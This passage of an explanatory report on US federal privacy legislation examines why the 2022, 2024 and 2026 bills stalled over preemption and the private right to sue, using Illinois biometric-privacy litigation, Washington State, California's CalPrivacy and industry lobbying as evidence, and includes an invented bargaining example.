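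The two bills had similar outlines. The Verge Today's *Lawmakers unveil bipartisan comprehensive digital american privacy rights act bill* reported that the new draft would largely override state privacy laws, while preserving some of the relief available under the Illinois biometric law and California's law. The FTC, the states and individuals could all enforce it. The draft banned forced arbitration for substantial privacy harm as well as for harm to minors, so more adults could have gone to court than under the 2022 bill. Cantwell said the draft's right to sue was stronger than the one in any state law.

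The right to sue gave Ted Cruz, by then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, a reason to oppose the bill. Communications Daily's *Cruz Sees 'No Chance' for Privacy Bill; Cantwell Ready to Move* (2024) reports that he criticized it as soon as the draft came out and said the bill as written had "no chance of passing". Democrats held a narrow majority in the Senate and needed Republican votes to reach 60, so Cruz's opposition was a serious problem even with Cantwell's support.

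A House subcommittee approved the draft in May. In June, shortly before the full committee was due to vote, McMorris Rodgers released a new version without the civil rights provisions. Those provisions would have banned companies from using personal data to discriminate, and required some of them to assess their algorithms and let people opt out of automated decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and credit. She was probably trying to win over conservative Republicans. But the provisions had helped bring civil rights groups into the coalition for a federal privacy law. In 2022, 48 public interest groups had written to Pelosi in support of that year's bill, praising its protections against discrimination, among other things. Civil rights groups turned against the new version, and several Democrats on the committee objected to it.

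The committee was due to vote on June 27, 2024, but McMorris Rodgers canceled the meeting shortly before it was to begin. Pallone blamed House Republican leaders for interfering in the committee's work. News reports at the time supported him, describing Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise as opposed to the bill, partly because of its private right of action, and unwilling to bring it to the floor even if the committee approved it. Civil rights groups emphasized the missing provisions, which had put Democratic votes at risk. McMorris Rodgers said she would keep working on the bill.

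Both accounts can be true. If the leaders were going to block the bill anyway, committee members had little reason to take a difficult vote on it. McMorris Rodgers had lost support among Democrats by removing the civil rights provisions, but she had not won over her own party's leaders. So those provisions were probably not the leaders' only objection, and perhaps not the main one.

The partnership behind the bill ended with that Congress. McMorris Rodgers retired, and Cantwell lost her chairmanship to Cruz after Republicans won the Senate in November 2024.

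### The 2026 bill

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who succeeded McMorris Rodgers, set up an all-Republican working group on privacy in February 2025. Its leader, John Joyce of Pennsylvania, introduced the SECURE Data Act, H.R. 8413, on April 21, 2026. The bill, formally the *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act*, had eight original cosponsors, all Republicans (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In *SECURE Data Act*, an analysis for IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan and Botero (2026) called the text "an opening salvo" that was likely to change in negotiations.

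The bill gives people the right to correct and delete their data and to opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. Companies need consent for sensitive data, such as precise location. Otherwise, the bill is much looser than the 2022 bill. Companies may collect whatever is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes they have disclosed, so a company that wants more data can often get it by adding a purpose to its privacy policy. The flashlight app could keep recording locations if its policy mentioned advertising and the user clicked to accept.

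The bill's preemption clause would bar states from enforcing any law that "relates to the provisions of this Act", as quoted in *The SECURE Data Act*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. "Relates to" is much broader than "covered by". Zweifel-Keegan and Botero thought the bill would probably displace state consumer privacy laws and registries of data brokers (companies that trade in personal data), and possibly some laws on particular sectors. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reported that Pallone said the bill would end Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data and Californians' ability to delete their data from all data brokers in one step. He also expected it to invalidate state laws on wiretapping, robocalls, breach notification, civil rights and children's safety online.

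EPIC's deputy director gave another example in her written *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald* (2026). Meta, Snap, YouTube and TikTok had just agreed to pay $27 million to settle a Kentucky school district's claims that addictive designs had harmed students' mental health. Many of the claims concerned personalized feeds and cited the companies' privacy policies. She argued that companies in similar cases would probably claim that the federal act blocked the suit. It is uncertain whether courts would agree, but the phrase "relates to" would give the companies a much better argument than the 2022 wording.

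Individuals could not sue under the bill. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it, but they would first have to give a company written notice and 45 days to correct the violation. Fitzgerald pointed to Texas, which had sued the insurer Allstate for secretly collecting and selling drivers' location data. Under the bill, Texas could not penalize a company for such conduct if it stopped within the 45 days, even if it had already sold the data.

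At a subcommittee hearing on June 3, 2026, members divided largely by party. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chairs the subcommittee, said that 22 states now had privacy laws and that the differences confused businesses and left people elsewhere unprotected. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* backed the bill and insisted on strong preemption. The bill's drafters argued that most of the state laws, like the bill, did not let individuals sue. Fitzgerald said that those laws were similar because of lobbying by large technology companies, and that passing the bill would be worse than having no federal privacy law. Her group had disliked the preemption clauses in the 2022 and 2024 bills but supported both bills because it considered their rules mostly stronger than the states'.

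Two Republicans also had doubts. Kat Cammack of Florida wanted companies to get people's explicit agreement before sharing their data. Cliff Bentz of Oregon questioned the value of online consent, since he often scrolled through policies and clicked "yes".

The bill has made little progress since. At the end of August, LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) listed 11 Republican sponsors, no Democrats, and no action after the April referral to committee. The bill will expire in early January unless Congress passes it in the next few weeks, which looks very unlikely. Pallone is in line to chair the committee again, and *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) named federal privacy legislation as a possible priority.

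### How much do the two disputes explain?

Preemption stopped the 2022 bill in the House. Speaker Pelosi gave it as her reason for not holding a vote, and no other obstacle there appears large enough to explain her decision. Democrats and Republicans had already settled the issue between them, and only eight committee members had voted to make the bill a minimum standard that states could exceed. The remaining dispute was mostly between California and everyone else, and California prevailed because one of its representatives controlled the House agenda. With a Speaker from another state, the bill would probably have passed the House.

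Cantwell could still have blocked the bill in the Senate. Her objections were mostly about enforcement, including the right to sue, so that dispute mattered there. Rivalry between the committees may also have played a part, since the other three leaders had made their deal without her and she had a competing bill. In 2024 she accepted broad preemption, which suggests that preemption itself had not been her main objection. Her choices that year fit either explanation, because she had obtained tighter limits on arbitration and had also co-written the new bill.

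Industry lobbying explains little of why the 2022 bill stalled. The technology industry widely supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times, although skeptics suspected that companies mainly wanted to override California's law before it took full effect.

The right to sue probably did more to stall the 2024 bill than preemption did. Cruz objected to it immediately, and House Republican leaders reportedly shared his view. Business groups had long opposed private suits, so lobbying may have mattered more here, but Republican leaders could have reached the same position without it. The civil rights provisions were a separate cause. Even if everyone had agreed on preemption and lawsuits, many Democrats would have had reason to vote against the June version, and some Republicans would have disliked the earlier one.

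The two disputes explain the Democrats' opposition to the 2026 bill better than they explain its lack of progress. Republicans have a majority on the committee and could have approved the bill alone, as they did in March 2026 with the KIDS Act, a package on children's safety online. Joyce had said he wanted a bill that could "earn consensus among committee Republicans", and the doubts that Cammack and Bentz raised were about consent. Perhaps Guthrie saw little point in a party-line vote on a bill that would need Democratic support in the Senate. If so, the two disputes still mattered, though less directly.

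Politicians have also changed their positions on both questions more than the word "deadlock" implies. Pallone led the opposition to a federal floor in 2022, when he thought the bill was stronger than any state law. Four years later he attacked the preemption in a weaker bill as "sweeping". Pallone, like EPIC, accepted or rejected preemption depending on what people would get in return. Cantwell made the same point in 2022 when she said "you can't preempt states with a weak federal standard". Guthrie and Bilirakis both voted in 2022 for a bill that let individuals sue, then promoted one in 2026 that did not.

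Guthrie and Pallone made such a trade on a narrower subject. On June 22, 2026, less than three weeks after the hearing, they announced a deal on the KIDS Act, which had left the committee with no Democratic votes. Democrats had complained that it would override too many state laws in return for too little protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026), citing a source close to the talks, reported that the new version would set a floor for state laws, protect children's data and create a registry of data brokers.

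The effect of the weak electoral reward for passing a privacy law is harder to judge, because politicians seldom give it as a reason for inaction. Fitzgerald cited polls in which people across the political spectrum wanted stronger privacy protection. But Pelosi was easily reelected two months after she came out against the 2022 bill, and defending California's law may have been the safer choice for her. Almost 9.4 million Californians had voted to strengthen that law in 2020, while voters had never had the chance to vote for a federal one.

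## Why is the right to sue over privacy violations so disputed?

Supporters and opponents of private suits both cite the Illinois law on biometric data, which the 2022 federal bill would have preserved. The Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people sue companies for fixed sums, and plaintiffs had filed more than 900 cases under it in federal court alone by September 2024. Business groups cite the law as a warning against allowing private suits.

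### The arguments on each side

Supporters of private suits first point out that the enforcement agencies are small. In 2019 the FTC's chairman, Joseph Simons, told Congress that the commission had about 40 full-time employees working on privacy and data security, while Britain's data protection regulator had about 500 staff. An agency that small has to concentrate on large cases. Fitzgerald of EPIC argued that public enforcers usually tackle systemic problems, so without a right to sue, a person would have no recourse if a company ignored their deletion request. She also noted that older federal laws on cable television, credit files and drivers' records let people sue for fixed sums.

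Lawsuits also force courts to explain what a vague statute means. Illinois judges, for example, had to decide whether Apple "possesses" the face scans and fingerprints that customers use to unlock their phones. They held that it does not, because the data stays on the phone, outside Apple's control, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *2023 Case Report* (2023). The FTC settles most of its privacy cases, so they produce few such rulings.

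Opponents object that fixed damages encourage suits over missing paperwork. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, argued in *BIPA's Devastating Effects on Illinois Businesses* that the Illinois law had done employers great financial harm "in response to little to no harm to employees". Opponents also complain that lawyers take millions from a settlement while each class member gets a small check. The Free State Foundation's *"Soon" (But Not Too Soon), House Republicans Introduce Privacy Bills* (2026) similarly favors FTC enforcement on the grounds that private suits give plaintiffs' lawyers the wrong financial incentives. Opponents also worry that judges will read the same statute differently, leaving companies unsure what they owe.

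### How the Illinois law came to threaten billions in damages

Before a company collects a person's biometric data, the Illinois law requires it to tell them in writing, explain why and for how long it will keep the data, and get their written consent. A person who wins a suit can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are higher. The company may also have to pay the person's legal costs.

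In 2014, 14-year-old Alexander Rosenbach visited a Six Flags amusement park on a school trip. His mother had bought him a season pass, and the park scanned his thumb to issue it. According to the complaint, the family received no written notice and gave no written consent. His mother sued on his behalf but did not allege that anyone had misused the thumbprint.

In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously held that people can sue under the state's biometric privacy law without showing any injury beyond the violation of their rights. The statute lets anyone "aggrieved" by a violation sue, and Illinois courts had long applied that word to people whose legal rights someone had invaded, whether or not they lost money. Private suits are the only way to enforce the law, and people can't replace a compromised fingerprint as they would a password,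 so the court reasoned that making them wait for an injury would defeat the law's purpose. It said that liability without injury gives companies "the strongest possible incentive to conform to the law".

The ruling made suits much easier to bring. Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues counted 12 new federal cases in 2018 and 173 in 2020 (*The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation*, 2025).

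The largest early settlement came from Facebook, which had used face recognition to suggest names for people in photographs. The judge doubted that the company's first offer of $550 million was enough, and Facebook raised it to $650 million. Under the final order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2021), every class member who filed a claim was to receive at least $345. About 22% filed, compared with 4% to 9% in a typical consumer class action, according to IAPP's *Facebook's $650M BIPA settlement a make or break moment*. Midpage's *In re Facebook Biometric Information*, a summary of the case, reports about 1.57 million valid claims, which implies a class of roughly seven million people. At $1,000 each, Facebook could have owed about $7 billion, more than ten times what it settled for.

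That estimate counts one violation per person. But in 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4 to 3 in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a new claim arises every time a company scans or transmits someone's biometric data without consent. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the hamburger chain, had to scan her finger to see her pay stubs and use the company's computers. The case potentially covered 9,500 current and former workers. *Each Scan an Accrual* (Jaworski and Herman, 2023) reported White Castle's estimate that it could owe up to $17 billion.

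To see how the sums grow, suppose a smaller employer has 500 workers who each scan a finger when they arrive and when they leave, 250 working days a year. It never asked for their written consent. The workers make 500 × 2 × 250 = 250,000 scans in a year.

| Method of counting | Violations | Negligent, at $1,000 | Intentional or reckless, at $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per scan | 250,000 | $250 million | $1.25 billion |
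| Per person | 500 | $500,000 | $2.5 million |

Counting violations per scan multiplies the damages by 500, from $500,000 to $250 million. A company of this size could probably survive the smaller judgment, but hardly the larger one.

The court in *Cothron* did give employers some relief, noting that judges need not award a winning plaintiff full damages and that nothing in the statute authorizes an award that would destroy a business. This soon helped the railroad BNSF, which had taken truck drivers' fingerprints at its railyards. In 2022 a jury had found 45,600 violations, one per driver, and the award came to $228 million. After *Cothron*, the trial judge threw it out because the amount was discretionary, and BNSF settled for $75 million, or about $1,600 per driver before legal fees.

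Illinois amended the law in August 2024. Under *740 ILCS 14/20*, a company that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, and the person is entitled to "at most, one recovery". A similar rule covers repeated disclosure to the same recipient. If the employer in the invented example also sent the fingerprints to a payroll company without consent, each worker might recover twice, once for the collection and once for the disclosure.

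The legislature did not make clear whether the limit applied to suits already in court. In November 2024 Elaine Bucklo, a federal judge in Illinois, held that it did, and nine days later one of her colleagues held that it did not. Bucklo changed her mind the following March. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the limit covers pending cases because it affects only the remedy, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). Illinois state courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of state law. These conflicting rulings support the complaint about inconsistency, although the legislature could have prevented the confusion with one sentence in the amendment.

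The limit helps employers more than companies with millions of customers. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) reported that the Seventh Circuit had refused to hear Apple's appeal against a class action. The $32.5bn equals $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people.

### Who has benefited from the suits?

The most detailed study of how settlement money is divided comes from a technology trade group, the Chamber of Progress. Harger (2023), in *Who Benefits from BIPA?*, searched a legal database and found 296 federal and 381 state cases. About 88% were disputes between workers and employers over time clocks. She then examined eight consumer settlements worth just over $900 million in total. Law firms received an average of $11.5 million per case, while individual payments averaged $506 and ranged from $106 to $2,281.

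Harger compares a whole firm's fee with one person's share, which makes the split look more lopsided than it was. The settlement agreements capped lawyers' fees at 30% of the fund on average, and at 20% in the Facebook case, so most of the money was available to class members, though administrative costs took some of it. A stronger criticism is that most class members receive nothing because they never file a claim. Even in the Facebook case, where an unusually high share of the class filed claims, more than three-quarters got no money.

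Her case counts are less reliable. She reports 121 consumer cases, but that would be 18% of the 677 cases she found, not the remaining 12%. She also counted 134 new suits in 2019, while *A Bad Match* (2021), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, put the figure close to 300. Fensom and colleagues, of the consulting firm Analysis Group, found that workers brought 58% of the 909 federal cases they reviewed. Time-clock cases usually stay in state court, which explains some of the difference between their figure for workers and hers. But in both her study and theirs, the typical plaintiff was a worker, even though much of the political argument is about technology companies and their users.

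The threat of damages per scan seems to have raised settlements only moderately. Edgeworth Economics' *Analyzing Biometric Data Privacy Class Action Settlements* found an average of $838 per class member before *Cothron* and $1,049 afterward, an increase of about 25%. Defense lawyers at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, in *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*, complained that plaintiffs' lawyers had used the prospect of "annihilative damages" to push up their demands. Opening demands may have risen, but companies did not end up paying hundreds of times more. Legal Newsline (2026) reported that new class actions fell in 2025 to their lowest level in at least eight years and that settlements also dropped sharply. The 2024 amendment is a likely cause, though companies may also have started asking for consent.

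None of these studies measured how many companies obeyed the law because they feared a suit, but some companies did change their behavior. As part of its settlement, Facebook agreed to turn face recognition off by default and delete face data from users who had not consented. Google's Nest cameras can recognize familiar faces, but Google removed the feature for Illinois residents. Harger counts this as a loss to consumers. Privacy advocates could call it a success, since the cameras also scan visitors who never consented.

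Texas has had a similar law since 2009, but only the state attorney general can enforce it. The state brought its first case under the law in 2022, against Facebook's parent company, Meta, and won a $1.4 billion settlement in 2024. So a public enforcer can obtain more money than a class action, but Texans waited 13 years for the first case. An attorney general would also be unlikely to pursue an employer with 500 workers and a fingerprint clock.

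### Why federal courts turn some plaintiffs away

Even if Congress copied the Illinois law, not everyone in Alexander Rosenbach's position could sue in federal court. The Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, so a plaintiff must have standing, which requires a concrete injury, and a violation of a statute does not always count as one.

The leading case began in 2011, when a California dealership refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his TransUnion credit report flagged him as a possible match for a name on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act on behalf of a class of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files.

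In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held, 5 to 4, that only 1,853 of the 8,185 class members could recover damages for false alerts in their credit files. TransUnion had sent those people's reports to businesses, which the majority considered close enough to defamation, an injury that courts have long recognized. The other 6,332 people's alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files, which the majority compared to writing an insulting letter and leaving it in a desk drawer. Congress had given all of them a right to accurate files and a way to sue, but the majority held that Congress could not turn a harmless violation into a concrete injury.

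Standing is less of an obstacle to biometric suits than it might seem. In the Facebook case, a federal appeals court held that taking face data without consent was a concrete injury. The Seventh Circuit reached a similar conclusion in 2020 about a vending machine that took workers' fingerprints, but it found no standing for the claim that the company had failed to publish a policy on keeping the data. A company that omits a required notice from its website is therefore much safer in federal court than one that collects data secretly.

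State courts set their own rules on standing, and Illinois does not require an injury beyond the violation. Justice Thomas warned in his *TransUnion* dissent that the decision could send such suits to state courts. Companies have often moved Illinois biometric cases to federal court and then argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing there. If a federal privacy law allowed suits only in federal court, people without a concrete injury would have nowhere to sue.

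### Compromises on the right to sue

Legislators have proposed several ways to allow private suits while limiting what they cost companies. Most of these proposals would have protected the hypothetical employer almost completely.

| Compromise | Example | Effect on the employer with 500 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Actual damages only | The federal bills of 2022 and 2024 | Most workers recover nothing, because the scans cost them no money |
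| Notice and cure | The 2022 bill, for suits against smaller companies | It can collect consent forms after a complaint and avoid the suit |
| Delayed start | Two years in the 2022 bill | Workers cannot sue during the first two years |
| Small-business exemption | The 2026 bill, which exempts companies with revenue under $25 million from the whole law | It is exempt if it takes in less than $50,000 per worker |
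| Suits for listed violations only | California's law, for data breaches | Workers can sue only if someone steals the fingerprints |

Limiting suits to actual damages matters most. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB2252* (2023), a bill that did not become law, would have let victims of the more serious violations recover their losses plus a fixed award no larger than those losses. A worker who had lost nothing would therefore have recovered nothing. Under the federal bills, a lawyer might still have taken such a case to win a court order and legal costs.

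A cure period weakens enforcement less if it is temporary. Fitzgerald noted that many states end the mandatory cure period after one or two years or let the enforcer decide whether to offer one, which gives companies time to learn the rules without excusing first violations forever. The list of violations that people can sue over can also be broader than California's. Harger cites a 2022 law review article by Emma Graham that proposed allowing suits under the Illinois law only when a company disclosed biometric data. That limit would have ruled out the time-clock suits over missing consent forms, but also Alexander Rosenbach's suit.

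Illinois's own compromise limits each person to one recovery but keeps the fixed sum, so people still have a reason to sue. But companies such as Apple remain exposed to enormous claims. Congress has already addressed that problem in consumer credit, where the Truth in Lending Act caps fixed damages in a class action at $1 million or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. A privacy law could set a similar but higher cap.

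### The same dispute in Washington State

Washington State's legislature has argued over private suits even though it did not have to settle preemption, because a state cannot override other states' laws. Democrats controlled both chambers when its main privacy bills failed, so party rivalry does not explain the failures either.

In 2020 the state Senate passed a general privacy bill almost unanimously, leaving enforcement to the attorney general. The House wanted consumers to be able to sue, and the bill died when negotiators could not agree. The following year the Senate passed another bill that did not let consumers sue. A House committee added a narrow right to sue, which let people seek a court order but not damages, and the full House never voted on the bill.

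Fitzgerald traces the model for most state privacy laws to a 2019 Washington State bill that technology companies helped draft. After the bill failed there, a lobbyist encouraged a Virginia legislator to introduce a similar one, which passed in 2021 without a private right of action. More than 20 states have since adopted versions of it.

Washington legislators tried again in 2025 with a bill that did let consumers sue. Foley (2026) reports in *The Proliferation Everyone Expected Didn't Happen* that business groups opposed it mainly for that reason, and that the Washington Retail Association called it "deeply flawed" and a burden on small businesses. The bill never left committee. Yet in 2023 Washington had passed a health data privacy law that lets people sue. That law covered a narrower subject and came a year after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, when many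 Democrats feared that prosecutors in other states would seek data about patients.

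## How do existing state laws change the bargain in Congress?

When Congress considered the Hollings bill in 2002, there was very little state internet privacy law to override. Today 23 states have comprehensive privacy laws. Companies that must follow all of them have a reason to want a single federal law instead. But if that law overrode the state laws, residents could lose protections they now have, and state officials could lose the power to enforce them.

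### How California got its law and its agency

The first of these laws began as a private project. Alastair Mactaggart, whose group later opposed the 2022 federal bill, had become worried about how much technology companies know about people. According to Confessore (2018), he discussed ideas for a state law with his friend Rick Arney, a finance executive. They settled on a ballot initiative, which lets California's voters pass a law without the legislature.

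In June 2018 the legislature passed a substantially similar bill, the California Consumer Privacy Act, and Mactaggart withdrew the initiative. Technology companies wanted neither, but they had reason to fear the initiative more, because California's legislature can amend an ordinary statute whenever it likes but usually needs voters' approval to change an initiative. Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (2021) quoted an internal Amazon update from 2018: "We strongly prefer no regulation". If a law became inevitable, Amazon planned to seek amendments to narrow it.

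Legislators wrote the act in a hurry. Francis (2025), in *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*, a report for the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the original version included no right to correct inaccurate data, no extra protection for sensitive data and no requirement to assess risks. In November 2020 voters approved a second initiative, Proposition 24, which strengthened the act and created the California Privacy Protection Agency, now known as CalPrivacy.

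The state's privacy law thus gained an agency, CalPrivacy, that defends it full time. CalPrivacy has brought more than a dozen enforcement actions, including one against Ford. In January 2026 it opened an online service that lets Californians tell every registered data broker to delete their data with one request. More than 280,000 people used the service in the first few months, according to CalPrivacy's April 2026 letter to Congress, *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act*.

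The SECURE Data Act, the House Republicans' bill, would let only the FTC and state attorneys general enforce the federal law, so CalPrivacy would lose most of its work. Bloomberg Government's *California Agency Girds for Fight Over Federal Data Privacy Bill* (2026) described the agency as "mapping out a survival plan" and sending its director, Tom Kemp, to lobby in Washington. Kemp hoped lawmakers might at least "raise the ceiling a bit", but the agency's board chair, Jennifer Urban, said "we cannot support any law that has a broad preemption provision in it". On that view, no federal ceiling would be acceptable, however strong its protections.

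An agency in this position would probably oppose preemption whatever the merits. But self-interest can't fully explain California's stance, because the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opposed the bill, even though he could still enforce privacy law under it. In Bloomberg Government's *California Among a Dozen States Opposing Federal Privacy Bill*, Bonta said that Americans needed a federal privacy law, but not one that weakened California's protections.

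### How the other states followed

Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont passed comprehensive privacy laws in 2026, bringing the total to 23 according to CCIA (2026), the computer and communications trade association. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, also includes Florida, which would make 24. Many lists omit Florida because most of its law applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that also have a large online advertising business, a smart speaker service or a big app store.

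BSA's *2026 Models of State Privacy Legislation* (2026), a paper from a software industry group, found that all but California's of the 22 state privacy laws in place that May shared the same basic structure. That structure comes from the bill that failed in Washington State in 2019 and passed, in revised form, in Virginia in 2021. Laws that follow it let people see, correct and delete their data and opt out of some uses, and they usually leave enforcement to the attorney general alone. Before the four new laws of 2026, about 39 million people lived under California's law and 108 million under the other model, according to Francis.

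Virginia's model is friendlier to business than California's overall, but it is usually stricter about sensitive data. Most states that use Virginia's model require companies to get consent before handling such data, whereas California lets people tell a company to limit what it does with the data.

There is good evidence that companies helped write the model. *Laboratories of Capture* (Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland, 2026), a report for the political reform group Issue One, says that a lobbyist working for Amazon wrote the text of Virginia's bill and gave it to a state senator. The senator introduced it on January 20, 2021, and both chambers had passed it by March 2. Amazon's political donations in Virginia had grown from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020. Reuters, which reviewed hundreds of internal Amazon documents, also reported that the company wrote the bill. Amazon called the premise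 of the Reuters article "flawed" and said the article relied partly on early, incomplete drafts.

Microsoft's president personally called Washington State legislators about the 2019 bill, and one of the company's policy directors crossed out parts of the final draft. Zeng and colleagues also report that Microsoft's lobbying spending in the state rose from about $389,000 in 2018 to over $1 million in 2019. This increase is weaker evidence because the spending appears to cover all of Microsoft's lobbying there, not just privacy.

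Lobbyists adapted to each state's politics. The Record's *In patchwork of state privacy legislation, tech lobby sees a single battlefield* reported in January 2024 that they offered Connecticut's and Delaware's laws as templates in Democratic states, and Utah's and Virginia's in Republican ones. Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator in Montana, learned that a lobbyist in Maryland had endorsed Connecticut's law without changes. When he proposed the same law for Montana, industry representatives tried to weaken it. "That pissed me off," he said, and Montana passed a relatively strong law.

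The states may have converged for reasons other than lobbying. Francis mentions lobbying but puts more weight on the instability of California's law, which is hard to copy because voters, legislators and regulators have kept changing it since 2018. (The Future of Privacy Forum itself receives money from large technology companies.) Legislators with few staff also find it easier to start from an existing text. Marjorie Smith, a Democrat who helped write New Hampshire's law, thought lobbyists had made a compelling case for similar state laws while Congress failed to act, but did not believe they had weakened her bill.

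### What do the differences cost?

Business groups agree that differing state laws are expensive, but they seldom estimate the cost. CCIA says varying definitions, exemptions and consent rules raise costs but gives no figure. Companies that welcomed the SECURE Data Act said it would save them billions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Government.

In the best-known estimate, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, calculated in 2022 that if all 50 states passed their own privacy laws, the laws of states other than their own would cost companies between $98 billion and $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years. The estimate is based on more than twice as many laws as exist now. Only three states had comprehensive laws at the time, so ITIF could not know how similar later ones would be. In a June comparison of state laws, ITIF (2026) still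 called the patchwork "unworkable in the long term".

In an earlier estimate for California alone, economists working for the state's Department of Justice in 2019 put the initial cost of complying with the 2018 act at about $55 billion. They assumed three-quarters of California's businesses would have to comply, which seems high for a law that exempts many small companies. Businesses have also already spent much of that money, and they would not recover it under a federal law.

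The bargain in Congress depends on how much a company would save if one federal law replaced the state laws. Those savings depend less on the number of state laws than on how much the laws differ. Solove (2026), in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, finds "more commonalities than divergences" among them. A company that already handles deletion requests from Virginians can use much the same system for Kentuckians.

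Companies can also follow the strictest law everywhere. In 2020 Amazon began to let all its American customers request their personal data, a right it had fought in California. In Tech Brew's *Will US AI regulation follow the same path as data privacy?*, Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said that companies that follow the strictest law are generally safe. But Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker & McKenzie, said in the same article that combining all the requirements into one national standard was getting harder and could make apps more cumbersome and drive users away.

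Delaware is an example of why Tam may be right about the future. Starting in January 2027, its amended law will cover companies that handle the data of at least 10,000 residents, down from 35,000, and will require them to investigate the third parties to whom they disclose data. No other state requires such investigations, according to *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. An unusual rule like this can cost companies more than several new laws modeled on Virginia's.

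### A bargaining example

State laws can make both sides want a federal law, but not the same one. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose California values its own law at 85 out of 100. A federal ceiling would replace it with something weaker, which California values at 70. A federal floor would leave California's law in place and add federal enforcement, for a value of 90.

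Complying with the state laws costs industry 50. A ceiling would reduce this to 35, because companies would have only one set of rules to follow. A floor would raise it to 55, because companies would have to follow the federal law everywhere and any stricter state laws as well. Each side accepts a federal law only if the law would leave that side better off than it is now.

| Outcome | Value to California | Cost to industry | Who gains |
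|---|---|---|---|
| State laws alone | 85 | 50 | Starting point |
| Federal ceiling | 70 | 35 | Industry |
| Federal floor | 90 | 55 | California |
| Federal ceiling with an exemption for California | 90 | 45 | Both |

Compared with current law, the ceiling saves industry 15 but leaves California 15 worse off. The floor leaves California 5 better off but costs industry 5 more. If each side can block a bill, neither version passes.

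One solution is to exempt California alone. The state would keep its law and gain federal enforcement, while companies would have two sets of rules to follow instead of 23. Congress made a similar exception for car emissions in 1967. But Maryland and other states with strict privacy laws would want exemptions too, and each would reduce industry's savings. Members from other states may also resent the special treatment, as Billy Long of Missouri did in 2022. A smaller concession might be easier. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, a privacy professionals' group, suggested to Bloomberg Government that Congress could change the SECURE Data Act to let CalPrivacy survive. That would preserve the agency's role but not the stronger rules it now enforces.

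A floor also becomes acceptable to both sides once state laws cost industry more than 55. If new laws push the cost to 60, a floor saves industry 5, and California still gains 5. This assumes that the floor's cost stays at 55 while states keep legislating. Fitzgerald of EPIC gives a reason it might. If the federal minimum were stronger than most state laws, companies that met it would satisfy those laws too, and states would have less reason to pass new ones. She adds that older federal privacy laws with floors did not lead to a large number of state laws on the same subjects. If states kept adding stricter rules anyway, the floor's cost would rise too, and industry might never want it. Even if state laws cost companies 60, they would prefer a ceiling at 35 and might wait for a Congress willing to pass one.

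The example also depends on the ceiling being weaker than California's law. In 2022 most outside experts thought the federal bill was stronger, so they would have valued that ceiling at more than 85. California's officials disagreed, partly because they expected their law to improve. A state that values the right to keep legislating will ask for more than a federal law that matches its current rules.

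Suppose that before 2018, having no privacy law was worth 60 to California and cost industry 30. California would have welcomed the ceiling, which it valued at 70, but industry would have opposed it because its costs would have risen to 35. Once California had its own law, both positions reversed. In general, a state privacy law increases industry's demand for a federal law and leads the state law's defenders to ask for more in exchange for giving it up.

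A weak state law may neither raise companies' costs much nor make the state oppose a federal ceiling. Suppose another state copies Virginia's law and values it at 65. Companies already have the systems to comply, so their costs would barely change, and the state would still gain from a federal ceiling it values at 70.

### Does the record fit?

Microsoft and other companies were already asking for a federal privacy law in the mid-2000s, when the states had little general privacy law, but the demand for preemption became more urgent after California's act of 2018. In April 2019 The Intercept reported on the fight over whether to overturn state privacy laws and on the technology industry's funding of privacy think tanks. Amazon said it wanted a national law instead of a patchwork of state laws, but when Reuters asked in 2021, it could not name a federal bill it had supported. Companies that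 wanted a federal law did not necessarily want the one proposed in 2022, and business was divided over it. Many technology companies supported the bill, but Zeng and colleagues argue that industry lobbying sharpened the disagreements that stopped it.

California has more to protect in a federal bargain each time it adds a right or a service. It and 11 other states now require companies to obey a browser signal that tells every website not to sell the user's data. The SECURE Data Act would drop that requirement and give the Secretary of Commerce three years to study the idea. CalPrivacy says this would take the right away from more than 100 million Americans, while Fitzgerald puts the number at 80 million. Opponents can campaign against this loss more easily than they could if people had never had the right.

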